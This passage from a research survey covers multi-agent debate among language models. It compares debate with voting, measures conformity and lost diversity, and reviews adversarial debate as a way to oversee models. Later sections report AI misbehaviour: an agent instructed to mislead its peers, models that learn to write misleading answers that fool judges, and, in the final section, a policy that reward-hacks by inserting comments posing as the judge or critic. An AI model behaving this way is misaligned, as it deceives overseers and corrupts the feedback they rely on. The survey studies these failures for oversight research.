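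After two exchanges, debate trailed the vote for Qwen because of arithmetic, where debate scored 76 per cent and the vote 99. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4 per cent and the vote 73.2. Debate also did worse on arithmetic than a single Qwen answer, which was right 81 per cent of the time. The theory that debate leaves beliefs unchanged on average doesn't easily explain that loss, so debate can probably do harm that the theory omits. For Llama, the vote was still 2.5 points ahead when arithmetic was excluded. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3 per cent on school-level word problems and debate 94.0.

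The researchers then tried to make the process favour correct answers. In one version, members kept any answer that matched the previous majority. In another, they adopted the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Both raised Qwen's average after two exchanges to about 76.3 per cent, still slightly below the result of voting, which takes less computation.

### When one good argument outweighs the count

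Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion because the members in their model weigh what a response contains. They assume that every question has one correct interpretation, or concept, among several possible ones. A member starts with some belief in each concept θ. It multiplies that belief by the probability of the question x under the concept, and then by the probability of each response z_j that it reads:

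P(θ | x, z) ∝ P(θ) · P(x | θ) · Π_j P(z_j | θ)

For example, suppose the patient on warfarin asks whether paracetamol is safe every day for a month. A member might read this as a general question about painkillers or as a question about drug interactions, and it initially gives the two readings equal probability. Four members reply that paracetamol is safe, and the fifth explains that weeks of use can strengthen warfarin's effect. A vote would favor the first answer 4 to 1. But if each short reply is 1.5 times as likely under the general reading, and the explanation is 20 times as likely under the interaction reading, the odds are 20/1.5⁴, or about 4 to 1, in favor of the interaction reading.

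Hu and colleagues prove that debate is more likely than the initial vote to produce the correct answer if at least one initial response fits the correct concept better than any other concept. They also assume that the correct concept leads to correct answers more often than other concepts do, that it makes the question more likely, that no member rules it out in advance, and that members' responses are independent once the concept is fixed.

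Members built on one model are likely to violate the independence assumption. Suppose each of the four short replies is three times as likely under the general reading. If they are treated as independent, their combined weight is 3⁴, or 81, against 20 for the explanation, and belief in the interaction reading falls from 50 to 20 per cent. If all four came from one shared misconception, they should count only once, and the explanation would outweigh them by 20 to 3. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) likewise concludes from this kind of model that debate can strengthen correct ideas when responses are diverse and entrench shared mistakes when they are correlated. The calculation also shows that one correct response doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the other responses can outweigh it.

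Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theorems describe different conditions. Debate has no expected effect when the members and the flow of information are symmetric, but it can help when one response carries more information than the rest. In their system, a single leader therefore answers first. It consults other members, one at a time, only if the token probabilities in its answer show low confidence. On MATH-500, answers in the most confident group were right 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50.9 per cent in the least confident.

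With Gemini-2.0-Flash, this system scored 87.2 per cent on MATH-500 using about 1,100 tokens per question, while the seven-answer vote scored 86.4 per cent using 5,200. The 0.8-point lead is only four questions, so the main gain is that the system uses fewer tokens. The method needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

### Confidence and better starting answers

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the counting model and changes two parts of the procedure. The first change is that each member states its confidence from 0 to 10, and the others give more weight to confident answers. If confidence is higher on average for correct answers, the expected belief in the correct answer rises.

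If a correct answer adds 0.8 to its count and a wrong one adds 0.4, the expected belief in the earlier example rises from 0.6 to about 0.65. If both add the same amount, it stays at 0.6. If the weights are reversed because members are more confident when wrong, it falls to about 0.54.

Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the members. The reward for confidence w, on a scale from 0 to 1, is proportional to log w if the answer is correct and log(1 − w) if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward before scaling is −0.11 for a correct answer and −2.30 for a wrong one. A second reward, for giving the correct answer during the debate, teaches members to use one another's confidence. This version of debate therefore needs training questions with known answers.

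The second change needs no training. The system samples ten initial answers and starts the debate with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. If each sample has a 20 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 67 per cent with five samples and 89 per cent with ten. Choosing for variety keeps most of that benefit but discards how often each answer appeared, which a vote would use. If six of the ten samples give the correct answer and the other four each give a different wrong one, the debate starts with one vote for each answer.

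The researchers prove that starting with varied answers helps, assuming that a debate never becomes less likely to succeed as the number of different initial answers grows. The example shows why this assumption might fail. In their data, initial variety correlated positively but very weakly with the gain from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

The table gives averages over their six benchmarks. Ordinary debate used five members and five rounds.

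| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with a varied start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Ordinary debate lost to the vote again, but both changes reversed the result. Debate with trained confidence also beat the vote on the two benchmarks excluded from training, by 1.5 and 3.1 points on Qwen and by 6.2 and 5.0 on Llama. However, the voters were untrained models, so part of the gain may have come from training that improved the members' individual answers as well as their debating. A vote among the trained members would have shown how much of the gain came from the exchange.

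### Correct answers that the vote misses

In October 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, broke the difference between debate and voting into parts that researchers can measure. Their main quantity is recoverable headroom, the share of questions on which at least one member is right at the start but the majority is wrong. The gain from debate is

H · R + M · I − V · L

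H is the headroom, and R is the share of it that debate recovers. M is the share of questions that every member initially gets wrong, and I is the share of those questions answered correctly after debate. V is the accuracy of the initial vote, and L is the share of the vote's correct answers that debate makes wrong.

For example, suppose the initial vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, only a minority of agents is right on 15, and no agent is right on the other 15. If debate corrects the vote on 40 per cent of the questions that a minority had right, it gains 6 questions. If it also solves one question that every agent had missed, but changes 5 per cent of the 70 correct answers to wrong ones, it gains 1 more and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 3.5 questions.

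Zhao and colleagues compared a vote among 20 samples with a debate among four members, using what they describe as a matched computing budget. On Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8 per cent and the vote 71.6. On OLMo3-7B, the averages were 60.1 and 58.2. Most of Qwen's advantage came from 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50 per cent and the vote 30. Without them, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. On OLMo, debate scored lower than the vote on both mathematics tests, by 0.7 and 3.0 points.

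To increase the headroom, the researchers created many variants of each model by adding small random changes to its weights, then chose four that complemented one another. One selection method used labelled questions to find members that together solved as many as possible. Over five runs, debates among these members scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary debate on Qwen and 2.0 points higher on OLMo. Another method, which needed no labels, gained 1.1 points on Qwen and 1.0 on OLMo.

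The researchers also checked whether the gain came from the final step, in which a judge could overrule the vote. Across four teams and five benchmarks, applying the judge to the initial answers raised accuracy only from 76.1 to 76.5 per cent, while applying it after two exchanges raised it to 78.3 per cent. The exchanges therefore improved accuracy beyond what the judge achieved alone, though by then the teams had also written three times as many answers.

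Debate leaves less room for further improvement as it continues. The team that the label-free method had chosen for Qwen on competition mathematics was also tested on 300 questions from other subjects. Before debate, at least one member was right on 84.0 per cent of the questions, and the team's vote was right on 72.3 per cent. After five exchanges, both figures were 76.3 per cent, because debate had turned some correct minority answers into majority answers and lost the others.

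Zhao and colleagues also tested whether members respond to arguments or only count answers. They used questions that the members had answered both correctly and wrongly, kept the candidate answers fixed and varied the messages that one member read. They removed every stated answer from a correct and a wrong explanation and matched their lengths. In all four combinations of model and test, the member favoured the correct answer more after reading the correct explanation than after reading the wrong one. This is direct evidence against the pure counting model, at least for the two models tested.

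Messages that stated the correct answer had a larger effect. Three such messages raised average accuracy from 32.5 to 65.5 per cent, but this result is less informative because a member that only followed its peers would also have improved.

### Whether different members help

Mixed teams seem an obvious way to break the symmetry in the counting model. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared teams drawn from several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with teams in which every member ran on the same model. The table shows two kinds of cooperative debate. In the second, each member has a different reasoning method, such as working step by step or writing a program. The scores are averages over three text datasets and three datasets with images:

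| Debate and data | Worst single-model team | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, text | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Different methods, text | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, images | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Different methods, images | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

The mixed teams never beat the best single-model team in these averages, but they came within a point of it in three of the four rows. Mixing therefore protects a designer who doesn't know which model is best, much as it does in voting, but it offers little once the best model is known.

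Giving agents different reasoning methods did not help on text either. With the same model in every role, debate between different methods scored lower on average than ordinary debate for all five models tested. On questions with images, it scored higher for all five, by 0.2 to 3.0 points. Li and colleagues suggest that images contain more complementary information for different methods to pick up.

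Personas had mixed effects in the experiments by Choi and colleagues. On school-level word problems, a team that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7 per cent by voting and at most 89.0 by debating. On medical exam questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 82.4 per cent by voting and 84.2 by debating, a difference of about five questions.

Comparing debate with a single answer can exaggerate the value of a partner, because a model may improve just by reviewing its own answer. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tested pairs of models in 21 settings. After one exchange of feedback, both models did better than they had with a single answer in 19 settings, but better than they had by reflecting on their own answers in only nine. When a third, larger model chose the final answer, the system beat self-reflection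 in 20.

### How many exchanges

Longer debates seldom do better than short ones. In experiments by Choi and colleagues where every member read every answer, average accuracy fell as the number of exchanges rose from two to five. The accuracy of the team that included a mathematician and a lawyer fell from 80.3 to 74.3 per cent on school-level word problems. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a third exchange added only 0.2 points. Li and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated with more rounds. Adding members helped somewhat more. Going from two members to six raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on competition mathematics from 53.4 to 56.6 per cent, though not steadily.

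A long debate can also overflow the context window, the most text a model can process at once. If five members write 500-token answers and the prompt keeps the whole history, the prompt for the fifth exchange contains 25 answers, or 12,500 tokens. With 3,000-token answers, it contains 75,000 tokens. If the system cuts off the excess, a member may lose the question or the best argument, and a fall in accuracy would then be weak evidence about the value of discussion. Experiments with many rounds need to report how long the prompts became and whether the system shortened them.

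### What remains unknown for the strongest models

These experiments used small open-weight models or older, cheaper commercial ones, so they don't show whether debate helps the strongest current models. The usual tests leave those models too little room for improvement to settle the question. GPT-5 working alone has scored 99.0 per cent on MATH500, which leaves only five questions to correct.

The formula for the gain shows how a method that helps a weak model could harm a strong one. Suppose a strong model's initial vote is right on 95 of 100 questions, only a minority of agents is right on three, and no agent is right on two. If debate recovers and spoils answers at the same rates as in the earlier example, it corrects about 1.3 answers and spoils 4.75. A strong model would have to spoil correct answers much less often to break even.

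Debate might well help more as models get stronger, because stronger models may be better at telling a sound argument from a faulty one. Zhao and colleagues found almost no gain over voting with Qwen2.5-3B but a persistent gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. Two small models aren't enough to establish a trend, though, and a model that already checks its work at length before answering may gain less from debate.

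A useful test would compare debate, voting and a single model revising its own answer on questions that the strongest models often get wrong. Each method would get the same number of tokens, counting those read as well as those written. The test would also count how often debate moved the group from a wrong majority answer to a correct minority one, and how often it did the reverse, since a small average gain can hide many changes in both directions.

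## How discussion makes agents more alike

When agents read one another's answers and revise their own, they usually agree more than they did at the start. This helps if a correct answer spreads, but it hurts a system that needs several views or several chances to catch a mistake. Separately trained models give similar answers even before they interact, so measuring the loss of diversity requires a comparison that separates the effect of discussion from this initial similarity.

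### Agreement in short debates

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) made such a comparison with teams of ten copies of one small model. The teams answered questions from GSM-Hard, a set of school-level word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of multiple-choice questions from five difficult subjects, including college physics and formal logic. Every agent answered once and revised twice. In debate, it read the other nine agents' answers before each revision, while in self-correction it saw only its own previous answer. A vote then decided the team's answer. Agreement in the table is the share of agents that gave the team's most common final answer.

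| Model and test | Agreement, self-correction | Agreement, debate | Accuracy, self-correction | Accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 73.0% | 83.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 46.5% | 67.6% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 55.2% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 81.7% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 64.0% | 79.6% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
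| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 84.1% | 83.5% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

Debate raised agreement by 8 to 21 points for Qwen and Llama. Ministral's agreement barely changed on MMLU-Hard and fell on GSM-Hard, where agents with a correct answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time after reading the others' work. Self-correction was more accurate than debate in every comparison, though the two differences for Llama could be due to chance.

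The paper measures conformity by the modal sycophancy rate, defined as the probability that an agent gives up its own reasoning and adopts its peers' most common answer from the previous round. The rate for Qwen on MMLU-Hard was 85.5 per cent, but the reported figures seem to count every agent whose answer matches the most common one, including agents that had given that answer all along. Ten agents that all answered correctly at the start and never changed their answers would then score 100 per cent. In one round, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B had a rate of 97.4 per cent, although only 2.2 per cent of its answers changed. When agents read solutions to unrelated questions instead, the rate on MMLU-Hard was still 24 to 25 per cent, which is what chance would produce with four options. Agents agree more in debate than in self-correction, and this difference is better evidence of conformity,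 but it is much smaller.

Having agents read fewer answers preserved more of their differences. When each Qwen agent read answers from two peers instead of nine, agreement on MMLU-Hard was 81.6 per cent, about the same as with self-correction, but accuracy stayed at 60.7 per cent. Starting with more varied answers had little effect on agreement after the debate. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered agreement among the first answers on GSM-Hard from 58.4 to 49.5 per cent, but agreement after the debate was 82.5 per cent, against 83.5 at the lower temperature.

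Debate also removed correct answers from the group, as it did in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. At the start, at least one Ministral agent was right on 57.0 per cent of GSM-Hard problems. This share rose to 67.0 per cent with self-correction and fell to 53.0 per cent with debate. A designer can limit the loss by storing every agent's first answer, so a later vote or synthesis can still use it.

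Debates that end in high agreement can be less or more accurate than self-correction. Debates among copies of Qwen2.5-32B ended with 96.5 per cent agreement and 58.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.0 per cent for self-correction. With Qwen3-8B, debates reached about 98 per cent agreement on MMLU-Hard and scored 90 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for self-correction.

### Mixed teams

Bertalanič and Fortuna also built mixed teams from five copies each of two models and compared them with the better of the two single-model teams. The mixed teams did worse in three of the four comparisons that used debate and in three of the four that used self-correction. Each result comes from a single run on 100 problems.

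The exception was GSM-Hard, where debate between Llama and Ministral scored 62.0 per cent, far above the 39.3 for an all-Llama team and the 20.7 for an all-Ministral team. The mixed team scored only 50.0 with self-correction, so debate seems to have helped.

Conformity is a poor explanation for the three failures, because these teams did about as badly with self-correction, where the agents exchange nothing. More of the loss probably comes from weaker members voting alongside stronger ones. The largest deficit, 25.1 points for Qwen and Llama on GSM-Hard, is also suspect. Before any exchange, at least one member of that team was right on 19.3 per cent of the problems, compared with 39.7 per cent for ten copies of Qwen and 45.3 per cent for ten copies of Llama. A mixed team should score close to those figures, so this one may have been given harder problems.

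### Variety in creative work

Agents debating an arithmetic problem should end up agreeing, but someone who asks for a story idea 15 times probably wants 15 different ideas. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 separate debates on each prompt and compared the final outputs. In each debate, five copies of one model revised their answers twice, and then a judge running on the same model picked the best. In a second condition, called voting, the judge picked from the first answers without any debate.

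Debate improved quality, with a larger Qwen model scoring outputs from debate 2.5 to 9.4 points higher than those from voting. The table shows the variety among the 15 outputs, measured by the Vendi score, which would be 15 if the outputs had nothing in common. Each cell gives the score for Qwen3-8B first and Gemma-3-12B second.

| Method | Research ideas | Argumentative essays | Practical problems | General writing |
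|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 2.58 / 2.66 | 1.54 / 1.72 | 1.52 / 1.66 | 2.21 / 2.61 |
| Debate, identical prompts | 2.47 / 2.44 | 1.47 / 1.68 | 1.48 / 1.60 | 2.21 / 2.58 |
| Debate, expert personas | 2.58 / 2.70 | 1.67 / 1.75 | 1.53 / 1.68 | 2.27 / 2.65 |
| Creative-MAD | 3.04 / 3.51 | 2.24 / 1.92 | 1.67 / 1.82 | 2.68 / 2.98 |

Debate among agents with identical prompts produced slightly less variety than voting in seven of eight cases and tied in the other. Debate among agents with different personas produced as much variety as voting or slightly more. The paper calls the persona teams heterogeneous, but all their members run on one model, so these results don't cover teams that mix model families.

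Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to two causes. Agents with identical prompts have nothing to keep them on different approaches, and agents that read every answer drift towards the majority's. Their method, Creative-MAD, addresses both:

- Each agent gets a "cognitive lens", an instruction about how to think (for example logically, emotionally or by analogy) that the system repeats in every round.
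- Each agent reads only the two answers least similar to its own, as measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If the other four answers have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 to an agent's own, it reads the last two.

Creative-MAD produced more variety than every other method in all eight cases, though even its best result, 3.51, is far below 15. Its quality scores were within a point of ordinary debate's, or higher, except on research ideas with Qwen, where it scored 71.5 compared with 74.0 for ordinary debate.

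The paper also contains a proof that variety within each debate is necessary for variety between debates, but this is too strong as a general claim. If all the agents in one debate settle on a river as their metaphor for time, and all the agents in the next settle on a thief, the two outputs differ even though the agents within each debate agree.

### A thousand rounds without a topic

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied much longer exchanges, in which three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds. The researchers told the agents in a prompt that they were in an infinite space without rules and could do whatever they wanted. Each agent saw the most recent messages plus older ones retrieved from a memory. The researchers ran the experiment three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

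They divided every run into blocks of ten rounds and turned the text of each block into an embedding, e_t for block t. The distance from the start is

1 − cos(e_t, e_1)

If this distance reaches 0.2 early and stays there, the conversation has moved slightly away from its opening and then got no farther from it. Variety between runs is the same kind of distance, measured between matching blocks of separate runs. Kong and colleagues also counted the distinct words used so far.

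Vocabulary kept growing, but the discussion's meaning soon stopped moving further from where it started. The last 500 rounds averaged a distance of 0.19 from the first ten, and the distance showed no clear trend in the second half of the runs. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, also suggested narrowing, as the effective number of topics in a block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

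The researchers call this semantic collapse, a strong term for what they measured. A distance that levels off doesn't show that the range of the agents' output is narrowing, and the Vendi score for short passages fell only from 0.72 to 0.70 on a scale from 0.1 to 1. The topic counts are the clearest evidence of narrowing. The models also remained different enough that a classifier trained on separate runs could usually tell which of the five had produced the text.

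### Comparison with Reddit discussions

In a comparison with people, teams of three agents discussed six questions taken from Reddit. The comparison used 20,000 tokens of each team's discussion and 20,000 tokens of the human thread on the same question. The average distance from the start was 0.51 for people and 0.37 for the models, and the Vendi scores were 0.56 for people and 0.25 for the models. Adjusting for the larger number of people in the threads reduced the gap in distance only from 0.14 to 0.13.

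Most of this gap seems to have existed before the agents had influenced one another much. Between the first and last parts of the discussions, the models' Vendi score fell by about 0.015 and the human score rose by 0.025, both small changes compared with the gap of 0.31.

In a larger comparison of 2,000 Reddit threads with the models' topic-free conversations, the models also stayed closer to the first message than people did. At the second message, the distance from the first was 0.69 for people and 0.28 for models. At the 92nd, it was 0.75 and 0.46, so the gap had narrowed. Reddit is also a high standard for variety, since people often reply to the original question without reading the other comments.

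### Thirteen interventions

Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways of restoring variety. Including the original setup and all the variants, they tested 73 conditions. The interventions changed:

- how the models sampled text, through temperature, longer replies or a method that avoids repeating earlier text
- what the agents remembered, by removing the long-term memory or by choosing more varied memories from it
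- the prompts, which included instructions not to repeat themselves, three contrasting personas, biographies of real scholars and a brainstorming exercise with assigned roles
- the agents, by using one, five or ten of them, by mixing GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, or by using models fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests
- the models' internals, through steering against sycophancy (the tendency to go along with others) or reinforcement learning for diversity
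- the environment, by switching to other software for running agents or by inserting random noise every 30 rounds.

None of the interventions reliably increased how far conversations moved within a run. Raising the temperature failed most clearly. Going from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36, but the average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The text at temperature 2 was often nonsense, and nonsense from different rounds has similar embeddings.

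Most interventions had only three runs of 200 rounds per model, so the tests could easily have missed moderate improvements. The mixed-team test used only one combination of models. Some prompts did increase variety for individual models. The results therefore rule out a large and consistent benefit from these versions, but better versions might still help.

Reinforcement learning was the only intervention that significantly raised variety between runs. In each round, Qwen-7B generated six candidate replies and received a reward of

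0.7 · log(1 − s_recent) + 0.3 · log(1 − s_start)

Here s_recent is a reply's similarity to recent messages, including the other agents' current ones, and s_start is its similarity to the first three rounds. A sensible reply with a similarity of 0.8 to both would receive a reward of −1.61, while nonsense with a similarity of 0.1 to both would receive −0.11. The reward had no term for quality, and only a KL penalty discouraged nonsense.

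The models learned to repeat meaningless sequences. These sequences differed from run to run, which increased the distance between runs by 0.26. Within each run, the agents moved abruptly away from their opening and then changed little. This failure is better explained by a reward that omits quality than by reinforcement learning in general, since methods such as Darling, which reward quality and diversity together, have increased both in single models.

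### Possible causes

Sycophancy can make agents more alike, because an agent that goes along with the others reduces the group's variety. But an experiment with Llama-3-8B counts against it as the main cause, at least in that model. Kong and colleagues steered the model in a way that cut its bias towards compliance by 58 per cent, and the conversations levelled off as before.

The evidence on alignment training is weaker. Two models fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests showed the same pattern, but making a model refuse less doesn't undo the rest of its instruction training, including the supervised fine-tuning that Fortier and colleagues linked to similar answers. A conversation between base models would be a better test.

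Kong and colleagues favour a third explanation, in which models condition on their own earlier text, so whatever appears often in the conversation becomes more likely to appear again. They examined induction heads in Llama-3-8B. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. The repeated token was the model's top prediction in 61 per cent of 759 such cases, and the copying strengthened slightly as the conversation went on. This shows that the model copies from its history, but not that copying causes the narrowing.

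The paper also notes that words common in the early rounds persist while rare ones disappear, but this is weak evidence because it happens in almost any text. If a word appears on average once in every two blocks, about 60 per cent of blocks won't contain it even if nothing is narrowing.

A single model talking to itself showed the same early movement followed by slowing, so the effect doesn't require interaction between agents. This is the best evidence for self-conditioning. The main measures also describe the whole conversation, not the differences between its participants, so they don't show whether three agents with distinct views would have lost them.

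These results may not fully apply to working systems, because the main runs had no topic, task, tools or new information, and agents with nothing to do may have little reason to explore. A medical system gets a new question from each patient and can look up research between messages. The only outside input in the experiments was random noise, which is a poor substitute for new facts and was tested on only one model.

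### One misleading member

Discussion also lets any agent mislead the others. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of three agents that revised their answers over several rounds. The misleading agent received a plausible wrong answer and instructions to argue for it confidently.

On hard competition problems, three honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B seldom changed their answers after the first exchange, and 89 per cent of the changes ended in a wrong answer. Replacing one copy with an honest gpt-oss-120b reduced this share to 35 per cent and raised final accuracy from 42 to 71 per cent. With a misleading gpt-oss-120b instead, the share was 90 per cent and accuracy was 22 per cent. Because gpt-oss-120b is a newer reasoning model, some of the improvement with the honest version may come from its ability rather than from its being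 different.

Nilayam and colleagues then tested panels in which one of the three copies was already misleading the others. The table covers questions that every honest agent first got right and gives the share on which at least one of them ended up wrong:

| Honest agents' model and test | Three honest copies | One copy misleads | One copy misleads, gpt-oss-120b replaces an honest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
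| Llama-3.1-70B, competition mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, competition mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, university science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Replacing one honest copy with gpt-oss-120b more than made up for the damage in mathematics and repaired most of it in science. The last column includes gpt-oss-120b among the honest agents, so part of the improvement may be that it was harder to mislead than the copy it replaced. Results for the remaining honest copy alone would show whether the replacement also made that copy harder to mislead.

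## Debate with opposed objectives before a judge

In cooperative debate, a member that argues confidently for a wrong answer can persuade the others, and none of them is rewarded for exposing the error. In adversarial debate, two debaters argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

### The rules and the payoff

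Irving and colleagues described the debate game in 2018. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which agent gave more true and useful information. In training, Alice's reward is usually the judge's confidence in her answer, r, and Bob's is 1 − r. The rewards always sum to 1, which creates the same incentives as a zero-sum game. If the game instead rewarded both agents whenever both seemed honest, they could collude by making false statements that supported each other.

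Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge doesn't need to compare every destination or know anything about passport services beforehand. Alice would also lose if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii in her second turn, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska. This rule keeps the debate on one line of argument, so it can stay short.

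The design assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an opponent can expose a false answer, and honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and they warn that people may judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. In their first test, the judge was a small image classifier that identified 59.4 per cent of handwritten digits from six random pixels. When an honest agent and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9 per cent of the images, whichever false label the liar defended.

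In theory, a short debate can settle a question far too large for the judge to check alone. Suppose Alice claims that 78,498 numbers below a million are prime, 41,538 of them in the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob, her opponent, names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after 20 splits only one number is left. The judge has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime.

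### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob can tell which half is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which he can't. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test tells Bob that the number has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he has to guess which, and he will probably challenge a true one. This obfuscated-arguments problem also arose in earlier experiments with debate, so it isn't confined to mathematics.

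Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with a different game, prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is right.
2. Alice divides her argument into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
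4. Alice divides that subclaim further, and Bob estimates the new parts. She gains if his new estimates differ from his old one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
5. When a claim is small enough, a person checks it, and the result replaces Bob's next estimate.

Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges. Exactly one range contains a factor, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each range a 90 per cent chance of being empty. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the range is empty and loses 0.9 in the tenth. Her expected gain is 0.9 · 0.1 − 0.1 · 0.9, which is zero. Bob can still give her original claim a probability near zero, because he knows that a factor exists somewhere.

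However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many of their parts. An honest Alice needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If a conclusion requires ten steps to all be right, a 5 per cent doubt about each step could add up to a 50 per cent doubt about the conclusion. By contrast, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority stands even if almost a sixth of all the studies turn out to be wrong.

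Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim. They also prove that an estimator can avoid losing, on average, to a dishonest prover that uses somewhat less computing power, even if the prover's argument is unstable. Their limit on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per step, so each step can have only a few subclaims. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the earlier definition of stability. These theorems are about idealised debaters, and the experiments below all use simpler games.

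### Self-play and the judge's weaknesses

Developers usually train debaters by self-play, in which one model plays both Alice and Bob with different prompts. This keeps the two sides about equally strong. The judge's verdict supplies the reward, so training needs no answer key. Developers normally keep the judge's weights fixed.

A model may learn to win the judge's approval instead of being right. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this for models trained without an opponent. They scored well with judges that reason before they decide, but partly by writing misleading answers that also fooled GPT-4.1 on a common benchmark. In a debate, the opponent is rewarded for pointing out such tricks, but it can also use tricks of its own. Training can also cycle. For example, both sides might become honest and lose the ability to expose lies, after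 which lying would be rewarded again.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama-3-8B to argue about short stories before a judge based on GPT-4-Turbo, which could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. In consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer with no opponent, training the model to be more persuasive did not make the judge more accurate. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants seemed to quote less.

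Direct refutation contributed little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68 per cent of the time with one consultant, 75 per cent when it read arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's, and 77 per cent with a debate. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for seven of the nine percentage points that debate added over a single consultant. Arnesen and colleagues also found that debates with a single turn, which leave no room for replies, worked as well as those with two.

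### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a stronger model and hid no source text from the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model supplies the reward, and reward hacking means raising that reward by exploiting the judge's errors. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.

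In the baseline, Alice wrote solutions without a critic, and the judge supplied the reward. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent in debate and 77.3 per cent when an answer key supplied the reward. Debate thus closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and answer-key training. The judge model could solve only 66.7 per cent of these problems itself.

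After the peak, the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Alice had learned to add comments that posed as the judge's or Bob's, and by 30 per cent of the way through training she did so about 90 per cent of the time. In debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the 2-point gain, because without an answer key developers can't see when to stop training. However, slower learning, rather than the critic, may account for some of the delay in reward hacking, because debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

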